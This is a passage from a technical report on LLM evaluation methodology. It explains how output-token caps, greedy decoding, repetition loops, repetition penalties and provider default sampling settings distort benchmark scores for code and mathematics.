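Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of a low cap by running Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled on four mathematics benchmarks, with caps of 8,192 and 2,048 tokens. The average score fell from 62.4% at the higher cap to 31.9% at the lower one, which 93.3% of the responses reached. In the same paper, they also compared two context lengths for Qwen3.5-9B. The table lists these results with those of Nie and colleagues and the one comparison on code.

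| Model | Tasks | Limits compared | Score at lower limit | Score at higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | School mathematics | 256 and 512 | 18.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 2,048 and 8,192 | 31.9% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mathematics | 8,000 and 16,000 | 36.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Code | 128,000 and 250,000 | 66.8% | 70.0% |

The four rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't form a single curve. But they fit the expectation that a higher cap helps most when many responses are cut off just before they finish.

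Only 6.7% of Qwen3-4B's responses finished within 2,048 tokens, but 31.9% were correct, so most of the correct answers must have come from responses that the cap cut off. Presumably the model had already stated its answer in these responses and was checking it. Even if every finished response was correct, about 27% of the unfinished ones must have been too. As with GSM8K, cut-off responses would be less likely to be scored correct on a coding benchmark, unless the extractor can find a complete program in the thinking.

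Accuracy fell because the cap cut responses off, not because they were shorter. Zeng and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to reason more briefly. These versions averaged about 1,900 and 2,000 tokens per response, close to the lower cap, and scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

A low limit may also have distorted the paper's comparison of commercial models. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.4% on the four benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.4-Mini. When Zeng and colleagues reran Gemini with a limit of about 8,000, it averaged 88.0%, and its AIME score rose from 10% to 80%. They did not rerun GPT-5.4-Mini, so the two can't be compared at the higher limit. The paper describes the lower limit as an instruction in the prompt to think for at most 2,048 tokens. But two large open models in the same table averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved no problems,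 which suggests that at least some models had a hard cap.

Gao and colleagues' comparison is the most informative for code. Raising Qwen3.8-27B's cap from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens added 3.2 points, or 16 correct responses out of 500. The cost of one run through the 100 problems rose from $18.95 to $26.95. Of the 150 responses that reached the lower cap, 124 also reached the higher one, so only 26 finished within the extra 122,000 tokens.

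Many of the 150 responses did not need the extra tokens. At least 115 contained code, and many had a complete solution that the model kept re-checking until it ran out of tokens. Others did not benefit from the extra tokens, including eight that became unstable and used all 250,000 without producing any code.

For this comparison, Gao and colleagues ran the model only once, with the higher cap, then cut each stored response to its first 128,000 tokens, extracted the code again and scored it. This works because the cap isn't part of the model's input, so the model would have generated the first 128,000 tokens in the same way under the lower cap. The comparison is also more precise because both scores come from the same responses, which removes sampling noise from the difference between them. Any evaluator who has stored full responses can use this method to find the score at every lower cap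 without generating anything new, but it can't show the score at a higher cap.

Raising the cap can also have almost no effect. Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to write responses of different lengths. When they raised the context length from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the truncation rates stayed about the same. Most responses that ran past 32,000 tokens also ran past 64,000, which suggests that many of them would never have finished.

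The test with a 64,000-token context checked whether truncation explained why the versions that wrote the longest responses were not the most accurate. Scores on the mathematics benchmarks still peaked at a moderate response length. The published scores at 64,000 tokens don't cover code, but the same peak appeared on HumanEval and another Python benchmark at 32,000.

A high truncation rate can mean that the cap is too low or that the model fails to end its responses. Raising the cap on a sample of tasks helps distinguish the two. If most of the truncated responses then finish, the cap was too low. If they run on to the new cap, raising it further will mainly use more compute.

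### The same cap holds different amounts of text

Tokenizers split text differently, so the amount of text that fits under a cap can change even between versions of one model. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and later Opus models also use it. It produces between 1 and 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous tokenizer for the same text, depending on the content. At 1.35 times, a 2,048-token cap fits only as much text as 1,517 tokens did before, and an evaluator would have to raise the cap to 2,765 to fit the same amount.

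The ratio for code could lie anywhere in that range, so evaluators should measure it on their own tasks. Anthropic provides a service that counts a text's tokens without generating a response, and open models come with tokenizers that anyone can run.

Small differences in token count matter most when the cap is close to the length of the program. Alizadeh and colleagues used a cap of 1,300 tokens, only 2% above the longest Java solution, which has 1,274. Their models come from several families with different tokenizers. If a model's tokenizer used 3% more tokens than the one used for that count, the reference solution would not fit. Counting the reference solutions' tokens with each model's own tokenizer or leaving a much larger margin would avoid this.

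Upgrading a model can cause several of these problems at once. Claude Opus 4.6 answers without thinking unless the request enables it, while Claude Opus 5 thinks by default, and the cap covers both the thinking and the answer. If an evaluator changes only the model's name and keeps a cap of 2,048 tokens, the new model may need up to 35% more tokens for the same program and must fit its thinking into the same limit. Its score could fall even if it is better at programming.

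## When greedy decoding runs into the cap

Some responses reach the cap because the model has started repeating itself, and greedy decoding makes this more likely. Each repetition tends to raise the probability of the next one, and greedy decoding has no random sampling that could break the loop. The model then keeps repeating itself until it reaches the cap, and the harness usually scores the task as a failure.

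### A loop in a simple function

In generated code, repetitions are often not identical. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (Dong, Liu et al., 2025) shows CodeLlama at temperature zero writing one `elif` branch after another. The conditions differ, but the probability that the next line starts with `elif` rises as the branches accumulate.

Suppose the task is to return the number of days in a month, ignoring leap years, and the model writes this:

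```python
def days_in_month(month):
    if month == 1:
        return 31
    elif month == 2:
        return 28
    # months 3 to 11 follow in the same way
    elif month == 12:
        return 31
    elif month == 13:
        return 31
```

The model should have stopped after month 12. Suppose it gave `elif` a probability of 55% at that point and the end of the function 45%, and that each extra branch makes `elif` more likely. The table shows the chance of continuing at each step.

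| Last month written | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| 13 | 80% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 14 | 90% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 15 | 95% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Still looping after all four steps | 38% | 73% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.2, a model that doesn't stop at the first opportunity will almost certainly keep going. With greedy decoding it could not stop at all, because `elif` was always slightly more probable than stopping.

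If each branch takes about 12 tokens, the model writes about 85 branches before it reaches a cap of 1,024 tokens. The output probably ends partway through a branch. Unless the extractor removes that incomplete branch, every test fails, even though the first 12 branches are correct.

A top-p filter can have the same effect as greedy decoding. With a top-p of 0.9, once `elif` reaches a probability of 90%, the filter removes every other token, including any that would end the function. Chen and Wang (2026) call this a lock in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* They repeated sentences and short lines up to 200 times in the input of 11 small models and calculated whether each model could still leave the loop. The models always could without the filter, but with a top-p of 0.9 they could not in 71 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature before applying the filter makes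 locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, a token that starts with a probability of only about 82% excludes all the others.

Even when a model can leave a loop, it can keep repeating until it reaches the cap because the chance of leaving is so small. Chen and Wang asked models for structured output such as JSON, tables and logs, with a cap of 3,000 tokens and no filter. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped to the cap in 53 of 360 responses and Llama-3.1-8B in 40. At a temperature of 1, Qwen3-4B did so in 24 and Llama-3.1-8B in none.

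Dong and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B on 512 prompts from coding benchmarks that had already led models to repeat themselves. With greedy decoding and a cap of 1,024 tokens, the model never stopped by itself. It stopped in 3% of cases at a temperature of 0.2 and in 58% at 0.8. The prompts were chosen because they had caused repetition, so these are not typical rates of looping. Stopping more often didn't improve the code, since 43% of the programs compiled at 0.8, compared with 46% with greedy decoding.

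### What the developers advise

Several developers of reasoning models warn against low temperatures. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 with a model card, a page describing the model and how to run it. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 in the card to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. In its 2025 card for Qwen3, Alibaba recommends 0.6 in thinking mode and advises against greedy decoding.

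Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, written for the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns that lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks, and advises developers who set a low temperature to get deterministic output to remove the setting. Evaluators who set temperature to zero for every model therefore go against Google's advice when they test Gemini 3 Pro.

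The guide does not specify how often Gemini loops. User reports show that loops can happen, but estimating the rate would also require a count of the requests that didn't loop.

### How often reasoning models loop, and why

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. Each model generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a cap of about 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times.

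All nine models looped with greedy decoding, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Harder problems usually caused more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of decimal places by hand. The table shows loop rates for the six models in both studies.

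| Model | AIME, greedy | Loop-prone tasks, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 70% | 41% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 48% | 42% | 43% |

Temperature does not explain the whole fall in looping, because Duan and colleagues also let the model choose among more tokens at higher temperatures (a top-k of 5, then 15, then 30). They applied a mild repetition penalty at all three temperatures, which may have reduced looping at each one. The two Phi-4 models were exceptions, since they looped more at 1.0 than at 0.6.

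Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping. Larger size seems to reduce looping in some families but not in others. In both studies, the larger of the two distilled Qwen models above looped less. But among the Qwen3 reasoning models that Duan and colleagues tested, the 8B, 14B and 32B versions looped on 36 to 40% of tasks at a temperature of 0.1, and at 1.0 the largest looped most.

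Pipis and colleagues think the main cause of looping is that models learn their training data imperfectly. Their best evidence comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's output. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, looped on only 4%. If the small model had learned that output perfectly, it would loop no more than QwQ-32B does.

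Such an error can produce a loop. Suppose the next step in the training data is correct progress 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. If a model can't tell the right step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% evenly over all five and gives each 14%. Returning to the start still has 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it every time.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on graph puzzles with these proportions. It solved 5.5% of them with greedy decoding, while guessing would solve 20%. In a version where the training data also included wrong turns, the model did much better at a temperature of 1. The higher temperature got it out of the loop but didn't correct what it had learned, so its solutions were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

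These two studies test models on mathematics, science and puzzles, so their rates may not carry over to code. Some newer models still loop. *ExpConCAD* (2026), which presents a system that turns written descriptions into computer-aided designs, reports that in 8.5 to 10% of samples, Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until it filled its context window. GPT-5 never did so in the same system.

Models can also loop at a recommended or moderate temperature. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 models at a temperature of 0.7 on requests for long lists. When they asked the smallest model for the 88 constellations, seven of eight responses looped. In one, the list was mostly right up to number 47, and every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans.

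### A cap chosen because of loops

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to predict the output of short Python programs. They capped output at 4,096 tokens for the DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder models because they had seen that longer outputs from these models "contain endless looping". They set no cap for the other five models: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and three from OpenAI.

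Giving models different caps may not have affected the scores, even though it looks unfair. If every output longer than 4,096 tokens was stuck in a loop, those outputs would have failed under any cap, and the limit only saved computing time.

The policy would be unfair if some of the longer outputs were sound. On randomly generated list-processing programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 85.7% and GPT-4o scored 91.3%. The cap would explain that gap only if it cut off an otherwise correct answer in about one in 18 of Qwen's responses. That is possible, and a truncation rate for each model would let readers check it. DeepSeek-Coder-7B scored only 24.6% on the same programs, and the cap is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

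The choice of temperature is harder to defend. Yang and colleagues sampled the two coder families at 0.2 with a top-p of 0.95, but ran QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 at the recommended 0.6 to prevent endless repetition. A low temperature and a top-p filter both make it harder for a model to escape a loop, so these settings may have caused some of the loops that the cap then cut off. Running the coder models at 0.6 as well would have tested this.

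### Telling a loop from a long answer

An evaluator can begin by searching the responses that reached the cap for repeated text. Lazaridis and colleagues flag a response if it ends with the same 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row, or if four consecutive lines are identical apart from list numbers. They compared this rule with human judgments of 81 outputs. About 88% of the flagged responses were real loops, and the rule caught 82% of all loops.

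The measured rate of looping depends heavily on the threshold for repetition. Under the strict rule that Pipis and colleagues used, QwQ-32B looped on 4% of AIME responses. When they instead counted any response in which a 10-gram appeared ten times, the figure rose to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same formula. Code has even more legitimate repetition, for example in a long table of values.

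A search for identical text would also miss the `days_in_month` loop, because the month changes in every branch. Dong and colleagues solve this by converting the code to grammar rules, which makes all the `elif` branches look the same. But a correct function with 12 branches also looks repetitive in this form, so the evaluator has to consider how long the pattern continues.

Rerunning with a higher cap is a more direct test, but it may not resolve every case. Lazaridis and colleagues found that, at longer token budgets, the larger Gemma 4 models could spend thousands of tokens rewording and rechecking one fact they couldn't recall. A text search for word-for-word loops won't catch this, and the response may still be unfinished at the higher cap.

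The evaluator can then rerun the model several times at the developer's recommended temperature. If most of the new responses finish and pass, greedy decoding was the problem. If they still loop, the model probably can't do the task reliably at either setting. The rerun should cover the whole benchmark, because retrying only the tasks that looped, which the model already failed, can only raise its score.

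A model can loop after it has already found the answer. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy AIME problems than on hard ones, because it often solved the problem and then endlessly repeated that it would now present the answer.

### Penalties for repeated tokens

Serving software also offers penalties that lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. There are three common types.

| Penalty | Change to the score of a token already used |
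|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | Divide by the penalty if the score is positive, multiply if it is negative |
| Presence penalty | Subtract a fixed amount, however often the token has appeared |
| Frequency penalty | Subtract a fixed amount for each earlier appearance |

Repetition, presence and frequency penalties can damage code, because code has to reuse brackets, commas, quotation marks and variable names. Suppose the correct next token is a closing bracket that has already appeared, with a score of 20, and the best unused token has a score of 16. Without a penalty, the bracket is about 55 times as likely. A repetition penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to 15.4, so greedy decoding picks the wrong token. A repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers it only to 18.2, and a presence penalty of 1 lowers it to 19, so greedy decoding still picks the bracket. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the score to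 15.5 after nine earlier uses, and greedy decoding then picks the wrong token.

Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, tested how repetition penalties affect structured output by asking Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON that followed 200 real specifications. The model produced valid output 97% of the time without a penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1 and 23% with a penalty of 1.3. The same penalty also affects different models differently because the software applies it by dividing their scores. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves the probabilities unchanged when there is no penalty, but it changes the result of that division.

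A repetition penalty can cause the truncation it is meant to prevent. Lazaridis and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.3 to a small Gemma 4 model and asked it for a Rust program 30 times. The model reached the maximum length in 22 of those runs, and its syntax got worse as the output grew. It replaced `writeln!`, a standard Rust macro that it had already used, with `writable!`, which doesn't exist. A penalty of 1.15 did no visible harm in this test.

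Presence penalties are gentler but often fail to stop loops. In Chen and Wang's test with a presence penalty of 1, ten of the 11 models stayed stuck in a loop on 77 to 100% of the repeated passages. The penalty stays the same size while the loop keeps becoming more likely. A frequency penalty counted over the whole text stopped every loop, but it also increasingly penalizes brackets that the program needs.

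DRY, a newer method, penalises only tokens that would extend a word-for-word repetition. It makes exceptions for line breaks, colons and quotation marks to protect formatting. Across five models and 1,800 requests for structured output, Chen and Wang found that 150 responses still looped to the cap with DRY. DRY also lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse expressions. Chen and Wang's own version counts how often the same continuation has occurred. With their version, one response looped to the cap and mathematics accuracy stayed at its usual level, but they did not test it on a coding benchmark.

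Ending a loop doesn't necessarily improve the answer. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), DRY cut the loop rate in long texts from at least 95% to between 27 and 38%, but judged quality hardly changed.

Evaluators may be applying a repetition penalty without knowing it. Hollows found that Ollama, a popular program for running open models locally, applies a penalty of 1.1 by default. With this penalty, a model at temperature zero does not always output its most probable token, and its measured accuracy may differ from that obtained with software that applies no penalty.

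## Default settings in the main model families

Temperature, top-p, top-k, the output-token cap and Ollama's repetition penalty all have defaults that can apply without the evaluator choosing them. A default can come from the serving engine, the provider's API, the evaluation harness or a configuration file that the developer ships with an open model. If a request leaves out the temperature, the value used depends on the software as well as the model.

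### Where a default comes from

Developers of open models usually include a file, `generation_config.json`, with their recommended sampling values. Meta's file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turns sampling on, sets the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9, and sets no output-token cap.

The serving engine determines whether those values apply. Transformers, a widely used Python library for running open models, loads the file automatically. vLLM's server has also done so since 2025, unless the operator chooses vLLM's own defaults. llama.cpp, an engine for running compressed models on ordinary computers, and Ollama use a different model format and fill in missing values with their own defaults.

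A provider's API can fill in missing values and also change the values a user sends. In early 2025, DeepSeek's API for its V3 model multiplied any temperature up to 1 by 0.3, so a request at the default of 1.0 ran the model at 0.3. An evaluator who set both the hosted model and the open weights to 1.0 would have compared outputs sampled at 0.3 with outputs sampled at 1.0.

The harness's settings usually apply, because a value in the request overrides those in the file and the engine. Defaults differ between harnesses, so evaluators who accept them can test the same model under different settings. The BigCode Evaluation Harness, which Hasan and colleagues used, samples by default at a temperature of 0.2 with a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 512 tokens, including the prompt. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, another common open-source program, uses greedy decoding and allows 256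 new tokens unless a task specifies otherwise.

### The same request in different engines

The table shows the settings each engine's 2025 releases used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when an evaluator sent a prompt without specifying any. The last column applies those settings to the earlier example, where `len`, `sum` and `0` have scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Software | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | New tokens allowed | Chance of `len` |
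|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 84% |
| vLLM chat server | 0.6 | 0.9 | Off | Rest of the context window | 84% |
| vLLM chat server, own defaults | 1.0 | Off | Off | Rest of the context window | 67% |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.9 | 40 | No cap | 78% |
| llama.cpp | 0.8 | 0.95 | 40 | No cap | 73% |

A paper could accurately describe any of these runs as "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with default settings". The Ollama figure leaves out the repetition penalty, which would change the probabilities further.

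The output limits differ even more than the temperatures. Twenty tokens are too few even for the short `count_vowels` function, so nearly every program would fail and an evaluator would quickly notice. A limit of 256 or 512 tokens is harder to notice because it cuts off only the longer programs. vLLM's older completions endpoint, which evaluators use for base models, allows only 16 new tokens if the request sets no limit.

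Engines can behave differently even when the evaluator uses the same settings. Transformers and vLLM apply the temperature before the top-p filter, while llama.cpp applies the filter first by default. With a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.95, Transformers and vLLM keep only `len`, as in the earlier example. llama.cpp filters the original probabilities and keeps all three tokens, because `len` and `sum` together account for only 91%. Applying the temperature then reduces the probability of `sum` to 0.7%.

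Across 200 such tokens, llama.cpp would follow the greedy path only about 26% of the time, while the other two engines would always follow it. The evaluator would have reported identical settings for all three.

### Defaults by family

The table lists the defaults of hosted models and the values developers recommend for open ones. The hosted rows are from the second half of 2026. Several open models are older, but evaluators still use them, and newer releases in the same families may have different values. A dash means the developer sets or recommends no value.

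| Model and release date | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Output limit, in tokens | Can the user set temperature? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 family (September–October 2026) | 1 | 1 | – | 128,000 (Astra) | Only at effort `none`, which some models lack | Medium (Sol, Terra and Luna) |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 (2026) | 1 | – | – | 128,000 (Opus 5) | No, Opus 5 returns an error | High (Opus 5), medium (Opus 5.5) |
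| Google Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 65,536 | No, the API ignores the value | Medium |
| Meta Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 0.6 | 0.9 | – | Context window | Yes | – |
| Alibaba Qwen3.6 (2026) | 1.0, 0.6 or 0.7, depending on use | 0.95 or 0.8 | 20 | 32,768 recommended for most requests | Yes | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 1.0 | 0.95 | – | 64,000 (hosted, thinking) | Yes with open weights; the API ignores it in thinking mode | – |
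| Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025) | 0.15 | – | – | Context window | Yes | – |
| Mistral's Magistral Small (June 2025) | 0.7 | 0.95 | – | 40,960 recommended | Yes | – |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS (August 2025) | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | Context window | Yes | Medium |
| Google Gemma 3 (March 2025) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 8,192 | Yes | – |

Recommended temperatures range from 0.15 to 1.0, so using a single value for every model will contradict some developers' advice. Recommendations can differ even within one company. Mistral recommends a temperature nearly five times as high for Magistral, which reasons before it answers, as for Mistral Small 3.2, which doesn't.

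Alibaba's model card recommends three temperatures for a single Qwen3.6 model: 1.0 for general tasks with thinking, 0.6 for precise coding with thinking, and 0.7 without thinking. With the recommended filters, these values would give `len` a probability of 67%, 84% and 81%, respectively.

A configuration file holds only one temperature, so a harness that relies on it will use the same value for all three purposes. An evaluator who follows the model card still has to decide whether the benchmark counts as "precise coding". Writing a secure function probably does, but judging in prose whether a function is secure could reasonably count as a general task. The evaluator should decide this before seeing the scores.

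Recommended settings also change within a family. Alibaba recommended a temperature of 0.6 for all tasks in Qwen3's thinking mode, but an evaluator who reused that value for general tasks with Qwen3.6 would not be following the newer model's card.

### How commercial models lost the temperature setting

OpenAI's reasoning models were the first major commercial models to stop accepting a temperature setting. Microsoft, which also hosts them, says the o-series, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5, does not support temperature, top-p, presence and frequency penalties, or token probabilities.

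OpenAI kept this restriction when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user who had requested a temperature of 0.2 quotes the resulting error: "Only the default (1) value is supported." Others in the thread rightly objected to the user's suggestion that temperature doesn't matter for a reasoning model. Such a model still draws its tokens from a probability distribution, and at a temperature of 1 it may draw thousands of them before it starts on the program. The restriction may exist because some reasoning models loop at low temperatures, but that would justify a warning as easily as a ban.

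OpenAI then brought back the temperature setting for use with reasoning turned off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities only when the effort setting is `none`. Since `none` was the default for both models, an old harness that sent a temperature of zero and no effort setting would have worked without changes. OpenAI changed the default to `medium` with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

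OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless effort is `none`. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for September 3, 2026 states that Astra does not support a custom temperature. The result of requesting a temperature of zero therefore depends on the model and its effort setting.

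| Model | Release | Effort left out | Effort set to `none` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Rejected | Level not available |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Accepted | Accepted |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Not supported | Accepted |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not supported | Level not available |

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject `none`, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. If the GPT-6 rule also applies to them, neither accepts a temperature setting.

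Where `none` is available, an evaluator can set the temperature to zero only with reasoning off. If GPT-6 Luna scores lower at temperature zero than at its defaults, the missing reasoning could therefore account for the entire loss. The evaluator can't check this because the test would require running the model at temperature zero with reasoning on.

The rules have confused developers. In another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user asked whether OpenAI had a definitive list of which GPT-5 models accept which settings. Another user gave the most complete answer, a table they had compiled of more than 20 models.

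Anthropic removed the temperature setting with Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 16, 2026. Setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error on that model and on Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Anthropic's Python library no longer defines these settings as of version 1.0, so a program that includes one fails before sending the request. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four breaking changes since Opus 5, none of which restores the temperature setting.

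Google phased out sampling controls more gradually. In November 2025 it only advised developers to keep Gemini 3 Pro's temperature at 1.0. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, its API ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and Google says that future model generations will return an error if these are set. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists that model's release date as July 21, 2026.

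To make output more deterministic, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules. This is a weak substitute for setting the temperature to zero. An instruction can make one kind of answer much more likely, but the model still samples every token at a temperature of 1.0. The instruction also changes the benchmark task.

OpenAI is also shutting down older models that accept a temperature setting. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and October 23, 2026 for several versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many published results at temperature zero come from these models, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat those evaluations once the models are shut down.

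### Other controls that went with it

Evaluators have lost greedy decoding, and they can no longer use Miller's method of scoring the probability of the correct token when GPT-6 models are reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities in that mode. They have to sample repeatedly instead.

A fixed random seed is not a dependable replacement either. OpenAI offered its seed setting only on a best-effort basis and has since deprecated it. OpenAI's reference page also lists stop sequences as unsupported on o3 and o4-mini, so a harness can't use them to end those models' responses at the next function, the way Chen and colleagues did with Codex.

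Google's newer models also don't accept requests in which the evaluator has written the beginning of the model's answer. Harnesses can use this technique to open a code fence, so that an instruction-tuned model starts with the program instead of an introduction. Google suggests using a system instruction or a required output format instead. An evaluator who switches to either will have to check that the extractor still finds the code.

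### When the software ignores the setting

When an API ignores a parameter instead of returning an error, the evaluation finishes and a false number goes into the paper. If an evaluator sends Gemini 3.6 Flash a temperature of zero, the model runs at 1.0 with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, the defaults that Google Cloud lists. In the three-token example, `len` then has a 67% chance of being chosen, not the 100% that the evaluator assumes.

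According to Google Cloud, a custom frequency or presence penalty does cause an error with the same model. Users who set a temperature and see no error could therefore easily assume that the API applied it.

When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, its API accepted a temperature setting without returning an error, but the setting had no effect on the output. The open weights did respond to temperature, so the temperature an evaluator reported might be accurate for a local run but not for one through the API.

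Software between the evaluator and the provider can also hide the fact that a model rejects a setting. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request for Claude Opus 4.7 includes a custom temperature, but OpenRouter ignores the value. Gao and colleagues used OpenRouter as the gateway for some models. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.openai_reasoning* documents a function that removes unsupported settings before requests are sent to OpenAI's reasoning models.

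Such software often recognises models by name, which fails when a new family appears. Older versions of LiteLLM, another gateway, checked for names beginning with `gpt-5`, so they passed the temperature through unchanged for `gpt-6-astra`, and OpenAI rejected the request. The result of running the same harness code therefore depends on the version of a library that few papers mention.

Gateways can lose the effort setting in the same way. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its standard effort field for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate verbosity field did set the effort. An evaluator who used the standard field to compare low and high effort would have run the same configuration twice and could have concluded that effort makes no difference.

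Evaluators can sometimes catch a dropped temperature setting by saving the full response. A sample response from GPT-5.4 Pro on Cloudflare's site includes a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.98. If a harness requested a temperature of zero and the response contains 1, something dropped the setting along the way. The values in use can also differ from the API's general defaults, as with the sample's top-p, which defaults to 1.

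If the service returns no such record, the evaluator can send one open-ended prompt about 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the responses should usually share a long opening, as the 1,000 Feynman texts shared their first 102 tokens. Responses that diverge within the first few words suggest sampling. The test is less reliable for a model with hidden thinking, because a small rounding difference in the thinking can change the visible answer from its first word.

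### What evaluators can still set

On most of these models, the main remaining controls are the effort setting and the output-token cap. Effort influences how much the model thinks, so it changes cost, response length and accuracy. It doesn't make the output repeatable, so the lowest effort setting doesn't approximate temperature zero.

Default effort varies between models and has changed within families.

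| Model | Default effort or thinking level |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium |
| GPT-5.6 | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium |
| Claude Opus 5 | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal |

An evaluator who doesn't set the reasoning effort and upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 compares a model that isn't reasoning with one that is, which exaggerates the improvement between versions. From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the default drops from high to medium, which probably hides some of the improvement.

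OpenAI's API reference lists medium as the general default for reasoning effort, but that was wrong for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The default depends on the model, according to OpenAI's reasoning guide. Setting the effort explicitly in every request avoids the problem.

Setting two models to the same effort level doesn't make them comparable, because a level doesn't set a fixed amount of thinking. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest levels. OpenAI's *Model guidance* suggests that developers moving to GPT-5.6 test one level lower than they used before, since the newer model can often match the old quality with fewer tokens. The medium levels at OpenAI and Anthropic are even less likely to match.

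Thinking is also becoming harder to turn off. Evaluators can turn it off in Claude Opus 5 at high effort or below, but not in Opus 5.5. They therefore can't extend a series of results measured with thinking off to Opus 5.5, and the nearest option is a low effort level with a larger output-token limit.

OpenAI's reference lists no default output-token cap, while Anthropic's API requires the user to set one. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for thinking and output when starting with its reasoning models, almost 50 times the BigCode harness's 512. The maximum cap also varies by model. Gemini 3.6 Flash's is 65,536 tokens, so an evaluator who gives every model 128,000, as Gao and colleagues did, can't include it on equal terms.

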